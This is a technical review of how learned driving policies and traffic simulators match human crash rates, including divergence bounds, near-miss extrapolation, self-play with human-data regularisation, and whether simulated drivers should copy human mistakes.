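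Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* that most virtual tests still concentrate on avoiding collisions and don't match what regulators ask for when they authorise and monitor vehicles. They propose judging careful and competent behaviour both in single scenarios and overall. This would measure how well a vehicle drives, so a high score wouldn't show that the same policy is suitable for simulating human drivers. According to the 2023 survey, models used for that purpose should be human-like and react to others, and a human-like path doesn't prove that a model reacts.

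## Can a small divergence guarantee a human-like crash rate?

In theory, a small enough divergence can guarantee a human-like crash rate, but it would have to be far smaller than anyone could realistically measure. Crashes are the hardest part of human driving to match because they are rare. *TeraSim* (2025), a paper on a traffic simulator built to expose unknown hazards, puts the average human rate at 1.86 crashes per million miles, or one every 540,000 miles. At 30 mph, the 570 hours in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset would cover about 17,000 miles, over which human drivers would average about 0.03 crashes.

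Ordinary driving dominates every average. Suppose a policy drives exactly like people except that it crashes in one of every thousand eight-second scenes, thousands of times the human rate. Its average collision likelihood on the Waymo benchmark would fall by about 0.001, and its realism score by about 0.00025, which is less than half the gap between two of the leading models.

### How many crashes a small divergence allows

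Let P be the distribution of whole segments of human driving, and *p* the probability that a segment contains a crash. Let Q and *q* be the same for the policy. The KL divergence between the whole segments is at least as large as the divergence between the two crash probabilities:

KL(Q‖P) ≥ *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

The left side adds up Q(x) ln(Q(x)/P(x)) over every possible segment x. The log sum inequality states that merging the terms of such a sum can't increase it:

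Σ aᵢ ln(aᵢ/bᵢ) ≥ a ln(a/b)

where a and b are the totals of the aᵢ and the bᵢ. Merging all the segments with a crash into one term, and all those without a crash into another, gives the right side of the bound. The two sides are equal when the policy has the same kinds of crashes as people and otherwise drives exactly as they do, so that only the number of crashes differs.

Suppose human drivers crash in one of every million driving segments. At the crash rate in *TeraSim*, each segment would be about half a mile long, or a minute's drive at 30 mph. The table shows the highest crash rate a learned policy could have at each divergence. The last column uses Pinsker's inequality, a better-known bound.

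| KL divergence | Crashes per million segments, policy to human | Crashes per million segments, human to policy | Crashes per million segments, Pinsker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 1,570 | 9,960 | 70,700 |
| 0.0001 nats | 38 | 106 | 7,070 |
| 0.000001 nats | 2.7 | 3.1 | 708 |

A divergence of 0.01 nats from policy to human still allows about 1.6 crashes per thousand segments, or one every 340 miles. The same divergence from human to policy allows about 10 crashes per thousand segments, because it gives little weight to things people rarely do.

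The policy is guaranteed to crash at no more than double the human rate only if its divergence from human driving is at most about 0.0000004 nats (2*p* ln 2 − *p*, for a small human crash probability *p*). At ten decisions a second, that is less than a billionth of a nat per decision.

Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in the probability of any event:

|*q* − *p*| ≤ √(KL/2)

Pinsker's inequality holds for both directions of the divergence, but it is a poor tool for rare events because its bound does not depend on how small the human crash probability *p* is. If *p* is one in a million, using the inequality to rule out more than double the human crash rate would require a divergence of at most 2 × 10⁻¹² nats, about 200,000 times stricter than necessary.

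A simulator can also have too few crashes. A policy that never crashed but otherwise matched human drivers perfectly would have a policy-to-human divergence of only 0.000001 nats. The human-to-policy divergence would be infinite, but any smoothing would make it finite.

These figures are worst cases. For a policy to reach 1,570 crashes per million segments, all of its divergence would have to come from crashing more often than people do, whereas real policies also differ from people in many harmless ways. A policy with a divergence of 0.01 nats could therefore crash exactly as often as people do.

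The bound also requires the divergence between whole segments, but researchers usually measure something narrower, such as the divergence between speeds. Many different segments can have the same speeds, so comparing only speeds can lower the divergence but never raise it. A divergence of 0.01 nats between speeds therefore sets no upper limit on the divergence between whole segments or on the crash rate.

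### Counting crashes directly

An alternative is to run the policy over many segments and count the crashes. If the policy crashes with probability *q* in each segment, the chance of seeing no crashes in *N* independent segments is (1 − *q*)^*N*. This falls to 5% when *q* is about 3/*N*, so a tester who sees no crashes can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*N*.

To show that a policy crashes in fewer than two segments per million, a tester would need 1.5 million segments without a crash. But a policy with the human crash rate would average 1.5 crashes over that many segments, and would have none only 22% of the time. A fairer test would run ten million segments and accept up to 12 crashes. A policy with the human rate would pass about four times in five, and one with double that rate would pass about 4% of the time.

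The segments also have to be independent. Running each of the same thousand recorded scenes ten thousand times would mostly show how the policy handles those thousand scenes.

### Fitting the crash rate in *NeuralNDE*

*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou and colleagues, 2023) presented *NeuralNDE*, a traffic simulator that was an early attempt to match human crashes as well as ordinary driving. The simulator's main test site was a busy two-lane roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where roadside sensors recorded each vehicle's position and heading 2.5 times a second. The roundabout had the fourth-highest crash rate in the state, and the team had videos and police reports of real crashes there.

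The training data covered much less time than the crash records. *Modeling Naturalistic Driving Environment with High-Resolution Trajectory Data* (Feng, Yan and Liu, 2023) reports that the model learned from seven hours of data from Sunday 2 May 2021, with about 17,000 road users. The researchers left out frames with pedestrians, cyclists or trailers. The crash types and severities came from police reports for 2016 to 2020.

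A neural network predicts how all the vehicles will move, and two further components deal with crashes:

- The conflict critic checks whether the next predicted step contains a crash. If it does, the simulator lets the crash happen with a set probability.
- Otherwise, the safety mapping network moves the vehicles apart. It learned to do this from randomly generated scenes, in which a simple rule pushed overlapping vehicles forwards or backwards along their headings until they no longer touched.

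Yan and colleagues ran about 15,000 hours of simulation for the crash statistics and used 100 of those hours for everything else. They compared simulated and real distributions of speed, the distance between vehicles, and the gaps and speeds at which drivers yielded, using the Hellinger distance and KL divergence. *NeuralNDE* reproduced these distributions closely, and its vehicles yielded much more realistically than those in the rule-based simulator SUMO.

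The simulated crash rate was 1.25 per 10,000 km, compared with 1.21 in reality, and the mix of crash types was also close. But the team had adjusted the probability of accepting a crash until those two statistics matched. If the simulated crash rate was twice the real one, they halved the probability and ran the simulation again. They then adjusted it separately for each type of crash. The match shows that the adjustment worked, but it doesn't show that the model could have predicted the crash rate of a roundabout that had no crash records.

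Results that the team didn't tune are better evidence. *NeuralNDE* also came close to the real distributions of crash severity, which the team estimated from how abruptly each vehicle's velocity changed on impact, and of two near-miss measures. These were the distance between vehicles less than 10 m apart and post-encroachment time, which is the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and another arriving there.

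The safety mapping network also provides direct evidence that realistic ordinary driving doesn't guarantee a human-like crash rate. Yan and colleagues describe the underlying driving model as accurate in normal conditions, but adding the network reduced the error in its crash rate by several orders of magnitude.

The real crash rate at the roundabout was about 100 times the average in *TeraSim*. A "human-like crash rate" therefore has to be defined for a particular place and kind of driving. It also has to specify what counts as a crash, since police reports miss many minor ones.

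### Giving simulated drivers human errors

Later work from the same group tries to reproduce the causes of human crashes. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) accept that simulated vehicles can drive realistically and still produce dangerous events at the wrong rate. In their simulator, each vehicle has a small chance at every step of ignoring one of its six nearest neighbours for a while, which can lead to a dangerous cut-in, a crash at a roundabout or a badly judged turn.

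The researchers then scale the probabilities of different errors until the simulated mix of crashes matches real statistics. They assume that doubling an error's probability doubles the crashes it causes. Because this holds only for small changes, they limit each adjustment to between half and double, then rerun the simulation and repeat. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), an earlier account of the method, used five years of Michigan crash data as the real statistics.

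This approach is still fitted to the recorded crash rate, so matching that rate is no more a prediction than it was in *NeuralNDE*. But an inattentive simulated driver could respond sensibly to a new situation, such as an autonomous car that brakes unusually early. A fixed probability of accepting crashes may not work there, because it was tuned to the old traffic.

To avoid simulating billions of miles, the researchers make dangerous behaviour more common and correct for it afterwards. At each moment, the simulator estimates which nearby vehicle is most likely to cause a crash with the tested car, and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres more likely. If a manoeuvre is 1,000 times as common as in the original traffic, any crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. This technique, called importance sampling, gives the right average crash rate for the original simulated traffic.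 If that traffic is unlike real traffic, the estimate will still be wrong.

The group used this method to test Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, report 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. An error of a factor of two in the simulated traffic wouldn't change the conclusion about a system this unsafe, but it could easily do so for a vehicle about as safe as human drivers.

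Some simulators make crashes more common and don't correct for it, because they have a different purpose. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents *CrashSim*, which uses reconstructions of real crashes to generate thousands of crashes and near-crashes. The paper uses total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence to measure how closely the mix of crash types matches real statistics, and checks that simulated drivers brake before impact as people do. A close match on these measures means that the simulated crashes look realistic, but the measures don't test whether crashes happen as often as they should.

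### Predicting the crash rate without fitting it

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that *NeuralNDE* needed a correction spanning several orders of magnitude. They wanted to get a realistic crash rate from ordinary driving data alone, and they suspected that the usual models make extreme actions too rare.

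Their network predicts a vehicle's next acceleration and how uncertain that prediction is. They then compared two ways of modelling the remaining randomness. One was the bell curve, in which large deviations quickly become almost impossible. The other was a "shifted power law", in which the share of deviations larger than *s* predicted standard deviations is

(1 + *s*/*a*)^(−1/|*k*|)

Here *a* and *k* are fitted to recorded driving, and a larger |*k*| makes extreme actions more common.

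Averaged over the datasets, the bell curve's KL divergence from the recorded data was 0.423, only about twice the power law's 0.198. But the bell curve underestimated the probability of deviations beyond five standard deviations by a factor of about 71,000 on average. In simulations based on German highway data, it produced no crashes in 35.3 million miles, so by the 3/*N* rule its crash rate was almost certainly below 0.085 per million miles. That is more than 20 times lower than the human rate of about 2 per million miles. The power law gave 3.1 crashes per million miles.

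The factor of 71,000 probably exaggerates the fault in the bell curve's shape. It implies that about 4% of recorded accelerations were more than five predicted standard deviations from the prediction. No distribution can have more than 4% of its values that far from its mean if its standard deviation is correct, so the network probably predicted standard deviations that were too small on some datasets. A wider bell curve would have matched the data much better at that distance, although it would still have made the most extreme actions too rare.

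The match with the human crash rate is also less precise than it seems. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference between the two crash rates, 3.1 and 2, but their test statistic implies that the simulation produced only about four to six crashes. With so few crashes, the simulated rate could easily be double the human rate. The match is still more impressive than it would be if the model had been adjusted to produce it.

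### Using near misses

Near misses are much more common than crashes, so a tester can compare their rates with far less data. The divergence bound is also less demanding for near misses. If people have a near miss in one segment in a thousand, a policy-to-human divergence of 0.0004 nats guarantees that the policy has no more than double that rate. For crashes that occur in one segment in a million, the divergence would have to be 1,000 times smaller to give the same guarantee. However, the near-miss guarantee doesn't limit crashes, so the tester also needs to know how near misses relate to crashes.

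*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) tested whether simulated near misses could predict real crashes at five junctions with traffic lights in Leeds, England. The researchers simulated five hours at each junction using a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of traffic from 19 countries. For comparison, they also ran SUMO with its default settings.

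The learned traffic was close to field data from junctions of this kind. The KL divergence was 0.025 for time to collision and 0.096 for speed, compared with 0.106 and 0.292 for SUMO. But the learned traffic's crash rates were far from the real ones. Scaled up to a year, its crashes came to 47,304 at one junction, 1,752 at another and none at the other three, while police had recorded between 0.33 and 2.67 a year.

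Five hours of simulation is far too short to measure a yearly crash rate by counting crashes. The figure of 1,752 comes from a single crash, and even no crashes in that time would be compatible with more than 5,000 a year. But the figure of 47,304 comes from 27 crashes, which can't be bad luck. The model did crash thousands of times too often at that junction, despite its small divergences.

To use the near misses instead, the researchers took the shortest time to collision in each encounter. They kept the encounters below a threshold *u*, often around 1.5 seconds, and fitted a curve to see how quickly they became rarer as the time approached zero, which would be a crash. This approach is called extreme value theory. The estimated share of these encounters that end in a crash is

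(1 + ξ*u*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ describes the spread of the times and ξ describes the shape of the curve near its end. When ξ is negative, as it was for all the learned model's fits, the curve stops at a finite point. If it stops before reaching zero seconds, the predicted crash rate is exactly zero.

The predictions were far better than the direct counts. When Liu and colleagues fitted each simulated hour separately and averaged the results, the learned model's predictions fell within the 95% confidence intervals for the real crash rates at all five junctions. SUMO's default traffic gave no usable predictions.

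That success is easy to overrate because the intervals were wide. Three crashes in three years, for example, gives an interval of 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year. A guess of 1.5 crashes a year for every junction would also have fallen within all five intervals. The learned model did at least identify the junction with the most crashes, though it predicted 4.25 a year there and the real rate was 2.67.

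The results also depended heavily on how the researchers fitted the curve. When they pooled the five hours before fitting, only three of the five predictions fell within the intervals. The prediction for one junction dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01. At another, the pooled curve had a minimum time to collision of about 0.2 seconds, so it predicted no crashes, although police had recorded two in three years.

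This sensitivity follows from the formula. With *u* = 1.5 seconds and σ = 0.4, changing the shape parameter ξ from −0.20 to −0.25 cuts the predicted crash rate by a factor of 64. A few unusually close encounters can shift the fitted ξ by 0.05.

Near-miss methods also assume that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. That is plausible when two attentive drivers misjudge a gap and brake slightly too late, but less plausible when a driver has fallen asleep and never brakes. In the crash research that the Michigan group used, failures to notice a hazard accounted for about 41% of crashes and sleep-related causes for about 7%. A policy that reproduces misjudged gaps but not drivers falling asleep could have human-like near misses and still crash too rarely.

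## Does a safer or more capable policy drive less like a human?

Most learned policies drive much worse than people, so they can often become safer and more humanlike at the same time. But a policy that drove exactly like people would crash as often as they do, so making it safer should make it less humanlike.

### The trade-off curve

Suppose people arrive safely on 98% of trips in some set of scenes, and a policy arrives safely with probability *s*. The log sum inequality, which also gave the limits on crash rates, gives the smallest possible policy-to-human divergence between whole drives:

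KL(policy‖human) ≥ *s* ln(*s*/0.98) + (1 − *s*) ln((1 − *s*)/0.02)

| Safe arrivals | Smallest possible divergence |
|---|---|
| 80% | 0.298 nats |
| 90% | 0.084 nats |
| 98% | 0 |
| 99% | 0.003 nats |
| 100% | 0.020 nats |

Safety and human-likeness conflict only when a policy completes between 98% and 100% of trips without failure. This range is the Pareto frontier, where a policy can't improve on one measure without getting worse on the other. A clone that fails on 20% of trips is at least 0.298 nats from human driving, so it can become both safer and more human-like until it reaches the frontier.

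A policy that never fails needs to differ from human driving by only 0.020 nats here, and by even less where people fail less often. Other goals can require a much larger difference. If only 5% of human trips took less than six seconds, a policy that always arrived that quickly would be at least ln 20, or 3.0 nats, from human driving, which is about 150 times the difference required for never failing.

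A KL penalty chooses a point on the curve. Let R(x) be the reward for a drive x, P(x) its probability among human drivers and λ the weight of the penalty. The policy that maximises the average reward minus λ times its divergence from human driving is

π(x) ∝ P(x) exp(R(x)/λ)

If the reward is 1 for arriving safely and 0 otherwise, every safe drive becomes more common by the same factor, so the ideal policy drives like people but fails less often. With λ = 0.5, its failure rate would be 0.28% instead of 2%.

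Nobody knows P(x) for real traffic, and the measures used in place of the divergence can themselves create a conflict between safety and realism. In Cornelisse's test, human drives with the errors removed scored only 0.72 for realism, even though they are close to this ideal policy.

### Adding a safety reward to imitation

*Imitation Is Not Enough* (Lu, Fu and colleagues, 2022) was an early large test of combining imitation with reinforcement learning, using over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco. The policy learned to predict the recorded actions and incurred a penalty for coming within a metre of another vehicle or the edge of the road. The table shows policies trained on the hardest tenth of the scenes. A failure is a collision or road departure within ten seconds of log replay.

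| Policy | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress along the route, relative to humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural clone | 5.8% | 3.6% | 98% |
| Closed-loop imitation | 4.2% | 2.5% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.3% | 5.6% | 71% |
| Imitation with reinforcement learning | 2.6% | 2.8% | 88% |

In the hardest scenes, the combined policy failed 38% less often than closed-loop imitation. Across all scenes it was no safer, and it made less progress. The low progress seems to come from the reward, which did not include progress, rather than from a trade-off with safety. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the policy got much further without a large rise in failures.

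Reinforcement learning alone also produced far more extreme steering and acceleration than the human drivers did. Adding imitation brought the spread of actions close to that in the logs.

Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop*, set the objective as minimising the divergence between the policy and human drivers, subject to a safety constraint of no collisions or road departures. They point out that the constraint may not change the best policy, since the recorded drivers may not have collided or left the road either. It still helps in training, because ordinary logs contain few dangerous situations to learn from.

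They therefore trained on 465 highway recordings and 167 simulated scenes with events such as sudden cut-ins. They couldn't calculate the divergence, so they used distance from the recorded path instead. The combined policy achieved a better trade-off than the other methods they tested, both between infractions and path error and between infractions and the spread of accelerations.

A bad reward can still make a policy drive less like a human. *Analyzing Closed-loop Training Techniques for Realistic Traffic Agent Models* (2024) compared training methods on highways and found that a reinforcement signal "can destroy realism", although combining closed-loop methods could improve overall performance.

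### Self-play without human data

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained one policy over 1.6 billion km in their simulator, GIGAFLOW, without recorded driving. Instead of human examples, they used a reward that discouraged running red lights, drifting out of lane, reversing and abrupt movements.

Each simulated road user had its own random mix of reward weights, so some drove cautiously and a few would drive against the traffic. The policy had no access to the other road users' weights and had to handle all these driving styles. Up to 5% of road users were also occasionally blind to other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply at random.

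The policy was tested in Waymax, a simulator built on the Waymo dataset. The surrounding cars followed their recorded paths but adjusted their speed to the car ahead.

| | Collisions | Road departures | ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human drives | 0.61% | 0.32% | 0 m |
| Behavioural clone | 4.59% | 1.11% | 2.26 m |
| GIGAFLOW policy | 0.43% | 0.43% | 5.87 m |

The GIGAFLOW policy collided less than a tenth as often as the clone but strayed more than twice as far from the human path. Some of that distance comes from its speed, as it drove 7% further than the humans. Comparing its collisions with the humans' tells us little, because about 42% of the policy's collisions came from scenes in which it already overlapped something at the start. The researchers judged that the policy could have avoided only five of its 187 collisions, and that it was at fault in those five.

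Under the Waymo benchmark's 2023 rules, GIGAFLOW scored 0.62 for realism, higher than some imitation models. But a policy in which nobody moved scored 0.50 and had the same collision likelihood as GIGAFLOW, 0.947. GIGAFLOW differed more clearly from the imitation models in its likelihood for speed, which was 0.26, compared with 0.44 for MVTE, the winner of the 2023 competition.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also report that the policy averaged over 3 million km between incidents, while US drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. But in that test, the policy drove only among copies of itself, all set to drive cautiously.

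It is hard to design a reward that produces human habits. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* built on GIGAFLOW's ideas, but its policies did worse than GIGAFLOW on two benchmarks and learned to exploit the reward at traffic-light stop lines. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), which trained camera-based policies without human trajectories, predicts that the most capable real-world policies will use both self-play and human data.

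### Thirty minutes of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues measured how much human data self-play needs. They call their method spiced self-play because a small amount of human driving changes the whole policy, as a pinch of spice changes a dish. It has two stages:

1. Train a behavioural clone on the recording car's movements. For the 30-minute version, they used 200 nine-second scenes, or 0.04% of the Waymo training set.
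2. Freeze the clone as the reference policy, and train a new policy from scratch in self-play, using the KL penalty from human-regularized PPO with a weight of 0.075.

The second stage ran for 20 billion steps, equivalent to 63 years of driving, and took about 15 hours on one consumer graphics card. It used over 100 times as much self-play as human-regularized PPO. The reward covered only arrivals, collisions and road departures, so any other human habits had to come from the reference.

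Besides the 30 minutes of data, training used maps, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recorded scenes, which represent 125 hours of traffic. The policy caused a collision in 14% of log-replay tests when trained with ten scenes, compared with 0.7% when trained with all 50,000. The clone's data taught the policy how people drive, but the policy still needed to train in many different places.

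The next table compares the policies in log replay on 10,000 new scenes. The tested car counts as at fault in a collision if it was moving towards the other vehicle and that vehicle was in front of it. SMART is the imitation model and had extra closed-loop training.

| Policy | Human driving used for imitation | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Road departures | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
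| Self-play | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 0.680 |
| Spiced self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 0.725 |
| Spiced self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | about 0.725 |
| SMART | Full dataset (52 days) | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 0.755 |

Spiced self-play caused fewer collisions and drove more like people than plain self-play. Both could improve together because plain self-play had not reached the point where greater safety would reduce realism. More human data didn't raise the realism score, but it kept lowering the total collision rate, from 3.9% with ten minutes of data to 1.4% with 30 hours.

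SMART needed much more data than the spiced policy. When trained on 30 minutes of driving, it caused collisions in 12.5% of scenes. In its final results, SMART was more realistic but less safe than the spiced policy. This is consistent with a trade-off but doesn't establish one, because the two policies were trained by different methods and both may fall well short of the best achievable combinations of realism and safety. The spiced policy also knew the recorded destination, which SMART did not. That probably explains much of the spiced policy's advantage in completing routes, and makes its lower realism score more striking.

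The spiced policy's collisions were also less severe. Cornelisse and colleagues estimated how much each impact changed the tested car's velocity, which helps predict injury. With the three-hour reference or a similar one, the largest change fell from 14.8 m/s in plain self-play to 7.4 m/s, and the share of collisions with a change above 15 mph (6.7 m/s) fell from 23.3% to 2.0%.

The average change fell only from 2.10 to 1.78 m/s, but the reported shares of moderate and severe impacts in plain self-play imply an average of at least 2.5 m/s there. The shares also fit samples of 86 and 51 collisions, not the 213 and 62 listed beside them. If the smaller samples are right, there were 20 severe impacts without human data and one with it, which would still be a large difference.

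### Why reward alone leads away from human driving

The policies differed most clearly in pace. Plain self-play finished its drives in 3.8 seconds (38 steps) on average, while spiced self-play took 6.4 seconds (64 steps). The human drivers took up to nine seconds, because the destination was where the recording ended.

| Distance from the human drive | Self-play | Spiced self-play |
|---|---|---|
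| Lengthwise | 13.3 m | 5.6 m |
| Sideways | 2.4 m | 1.3 m |
| ADE | 14.1 m | 5.9 m |

Most of plain self-play's error was along the direction of travel, so it usually followed a route close to the human's but drove much too fast. The human data more than halved this error, though the spiced policy still drove too fast.

The policy hurries because of discounting. Reinforcement learning usually makes a reward worth less the later it arrives, in this case by 1% per step. At the start of a drive, arriving after 38 steps is worth 0.99³⁸, or 0.68, while arriving after 64 steps is worth 0.53. Suppose a collision happens at the moment of arrival, and the policy loses the reward for reaching its goal and also receives a penalty of 1. Hurrying would then have the higher expected value even if it raised the chance of a collision from zero to 11%.

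The same problem affects waiting at traffic lights. GIGAFLOW's discount reduces the value of later rewards by 18% after a one-minute wait, but by only 3% after a ten-second wait. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues therefore kept red lights to ten seconds or less in training, so that the policy had little reason to run them. In the San Francisco experiment, by contrast, reinforcement learning alone produced slow driving because its reward contained only penalties. These departures from human pace result from the discount and the reward, not from safety itself.

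Self-play can also settle on conventions that people don't share, such as driving on the wrong side of the road. These earn the same reward in training as human conventions, so even a weak penalty for departing from human behaviour can lead the policy to the human ones without making it less safe. This may be why 30 minutes of data was enough, although Cornelisse and colleagues say they don't fully understand how the reference produces its effect. In their videos, plain self-play squeezed through narrow gaps, while the spiced policy kept more distance and yielded at intersections.

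Human data also introduces errors from the recordings. Spiced self-play left the road 1.4% of the time, compared with 0.6% for plain self-play. When Cornelisse and colleagues replayed the inferred human actions, the recording car left the road in 0.8% of scenes, or 1.2% after they rounded the actions to the values available to the policy. The spiced policy's rate is close to that of the data its reference learned from. Copying such errors makes the policy somewhat less safe without making it more like a real driver.

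Adding noise to the simulation can raise the realism score. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues randomly shifted GIGAFLOW's simulated positions by around a centimetre to imitate the sensor noise in the logs, which raised its score by about 0.02.

### A measured trade-off in new cities

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* comes closest to measuring a trade-off curve, because it compares many versions of the same policy. The researchers trained a policy to imitate Boston drivers, then adapted it to Singapore through self-play on Singapore maps, with a KL penalty that kept it close to the original. They saved the policy throughout training and plotted each saved version's realism against its success rate, the share of vehicles that reached their destinations in time.

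| Policy tested in Singapore | Success rate | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Clone of Boston drivers | 42% | 0.680 |
| Clone of Singapore drivers | 55% | 0.701 |
| Self-play without a human reference | 99% | 0.65–0.70 |
| Adapted Boston policy, best versions | 87–94% | 0.770–0.757 |
| Human actions, rounded | 88% | 0.806 |

At first, training improved both measures. The share of drives that failed after the vehicle had left the road fell from 36% before adaptation to 0.9%. Staying on the road helps a car reach its destination and makes it drive more like the people in the logs.

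Success and realism conflicted later, among the best versions, where raising the success rate by seven percentage points lowered the realism score by about 0.012. A stronger KL penalty made the driving more realistic but reduced arrivals. Policies trained by self-play without a human reference reached nearly every destination but drove much less like people.

Two components of the overall score had also begun to diverge earlier, which the overall score did not show. During adaptation, the score for staying on the road and at a humanlike distance from its edges rose from about 0.55 to 0.87, while the score for speed, acceleration and turning fell from 0.51 to 0.42. The policy was learning where people drive in Singapore but moving less like them. Like the hurried driving in spiced self-play, this decline suggests that rewarding arrival conflicts with driving at a human pace.

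The success rate counts vehicles that arrive even after colliding or leaving the road, so the trade-off is between realism and capability rather than safety. The measured curve also shows the best this method achieved rather than a limit, since adding human driving data from Singapore produced slightly better policies on both measures.

### Why log replay favours human-like policies

Much of the evidence that human-like policies are safer is partly circular because it comes from log replay, where the other cars repeat their recorded movements and can't react. A policy that keeps to the human driver's path and timing will usually avoid them, while one that arrives two seconds early may hit a car that would have slowed down for it in real life.

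At-fault collisions in replay therefore partly measure resemblance to the log. The rule for assigning fault excludes many collisions where a replayed car hits the policy from behind, but it doesn't account for cars in front that would have moved. It can also clear a policy of fault when the policy brakes for no reason and gets hit. Collisions not counted as at fault rose from 0.6% to 1.3% with the 30-minute reference but stayed at 0.6% with the 30-hour reference.

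Lu and colleagues found the same kind of problem when they examined 40 failures of their combined policy and 40 of closed-loop imitation. In 15 of the combined policy's failures and six of imitation's, another road user hit the policy's vehicle after it had departed from the recorded drive. Some of those drivers would surely have braked on a real road, but log replay can't show how many.

A policy can also do well in replay tests without learning to cooperate. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some policies against replayed traffic instead of copies of themselves. These policies caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of replay tests, a lower rate than that of any policy in the earlier table. When they drove among copies of themselves, the rate was 0.8–1.2%, higher than for policies trained in self-play.

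For a harder test, Cornelisse and colleagues chose the 200 scenes in which the recording car's path crossed other paths most often, and ran each policy ten times per scene. They tested the policies with log replay and then with cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model, which react by braking for the vehicle ahead. The table shows at-fault collisions for SMART and for policies trained on 50,000 scenes.

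| Policy | Log replay | Cars that react |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play without human data | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Spiced self-play, 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
| Spiced self-play, 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Spiced self-play, 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| SMART, full dataset | 2.7% | – |

Spiced self-play and SMART perform about equally in these scenes, according to Cornelisse and colleagues' own figures, although they write that spiced self-play keeps its advantage. The advantage over plain self-play is clear in log replay and smaller among cars that react. With the three-hour reference it almost disappears. The standard errors of about 0.4 percentage points probably understate the uncertainty, because the 2,000 runs repeat only 200 scenes.

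Human data still seems to help when the surrounding cars can brake, but those cars follow simple rules and can't be confused or intimidated as a person might be. None of these experiments tested a policy on the road with people who could respond to it.

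## Should a policy reproduce human mistakes?

Real drivers get distracted, misjudge gaps and roll through stop signs, so a policy that matched them exactly would make the same mistakes. Montali and colleagues want simulated traffic to include such driving. Cornelisse would rule out collisions and road departures and measure human-likeness separately.

### The case for keeping mistakes

Montali and colleagues accept that people prefer simulations with fewer collisions, but they describe removing collisions as "trimming the tail of the distribution", because distracted drivers, close calls and crashes are all part of real traffic. Developers need these rare events to test whether a vehicle can cope with somebody else's mistake.

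Removing collisions can also hide the tested vehicle's own mistakes. CAD, one of the 2023 entries, discarded simulated futures that contained collisions. Suppose the tested vehicle causes a crash in 5% of rollouts and other road users cause one in another 1%. If the simulator discards all of these rollouts, the tested vehicle appears never to crash.

The Waymo dataset has few examples of dangerous driving to learn from. Montali and colleagues suggest searching real recordings for more close calls and collisions, or generating difficult starting situations.

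### The case for separating safety from human-likeness

Cornelisse defines human-likeness as "blending in", or behaving in a way that is statistically consistent with human drivers. She assumes that a policy that blends in will coordinate better with people on real roads. Crashing doesn't help coordination, so for nominal driving, when nothing is supposed to go wrong, she would make avoiding collisions and road departures a hard constraint, which a policy must meet regardless of its other goals.

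She thinks a policy that drives like people but never makes mistakes would also make ideal simulated traffic, because developers could control it. They could add a particular mistake, such as a driver failing to notice the tested car, and know what caused any crash that followed. If a model learned from logs how to crash, developers would find it harder to tell a realistic mistake from a fault in the model.

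The weakness of this approach is that someone has to decide which mistakes to add and how often. The Michigan group, for example, simulated lapses of attention and scaled them to match crash records.

### Real mistakes and labelling errors

Much of the disagreement disappears once the intended use and the source of the error are clear.

| | Simulated traffic | Policy that drives the car |
|---|---|---|
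| Real human mistake | Include at a realistic rate | Avoid |
| Labelling error | Don't copy | Don't copy |

The remaining dispute is mostly about how to put real mistakes into simulated traffic. A model could learn them from logs, or testers could add them deliberately.

Almost all the collisions recorded in the Waymo dataset are labelling errors, so it is a poor source for learning how humans crash. Montali and colleagues are right that simulated traffic should include crashes, but that doesn't justify matching these labels. Driving logs are a better source of close calls than of crashes, although Zhang and colleagues' comparison suggests that the Waymo dataset has too few close calls as well.

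### A rolling stop in both uses

Suppose 40% of drivers roll through a quiet all-way stop at 2.5 m/s (5.6 mph), and the rest stop completely.

In simulated traffic, rolling matters because it changes when a car enters the junction. If a driver brakes and accelerates at 2 m/s² and stands still for one second, a full stop takes about 2.3 seconds longer than rolling through. A tested vehicle that relied on everyone stopping might pull out in front of a driver who didn't. The test would miss this fault if every simulated driver stopped, so about 40% of them should roll. They should also roll in the same circumstances as people do, which means rolling when a pedestrian is about to cross only if people do.

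The policy that drives the car should stop every time, even if human drivers stop only 60% of the time. Always stopping puts the policy at least ln(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, from human driving. Eliminating failures that occur on 2% of human trips moves the policy only 0.020 nats from human driving, so removing a common violation can make it much less human-like than removing a rare crash.

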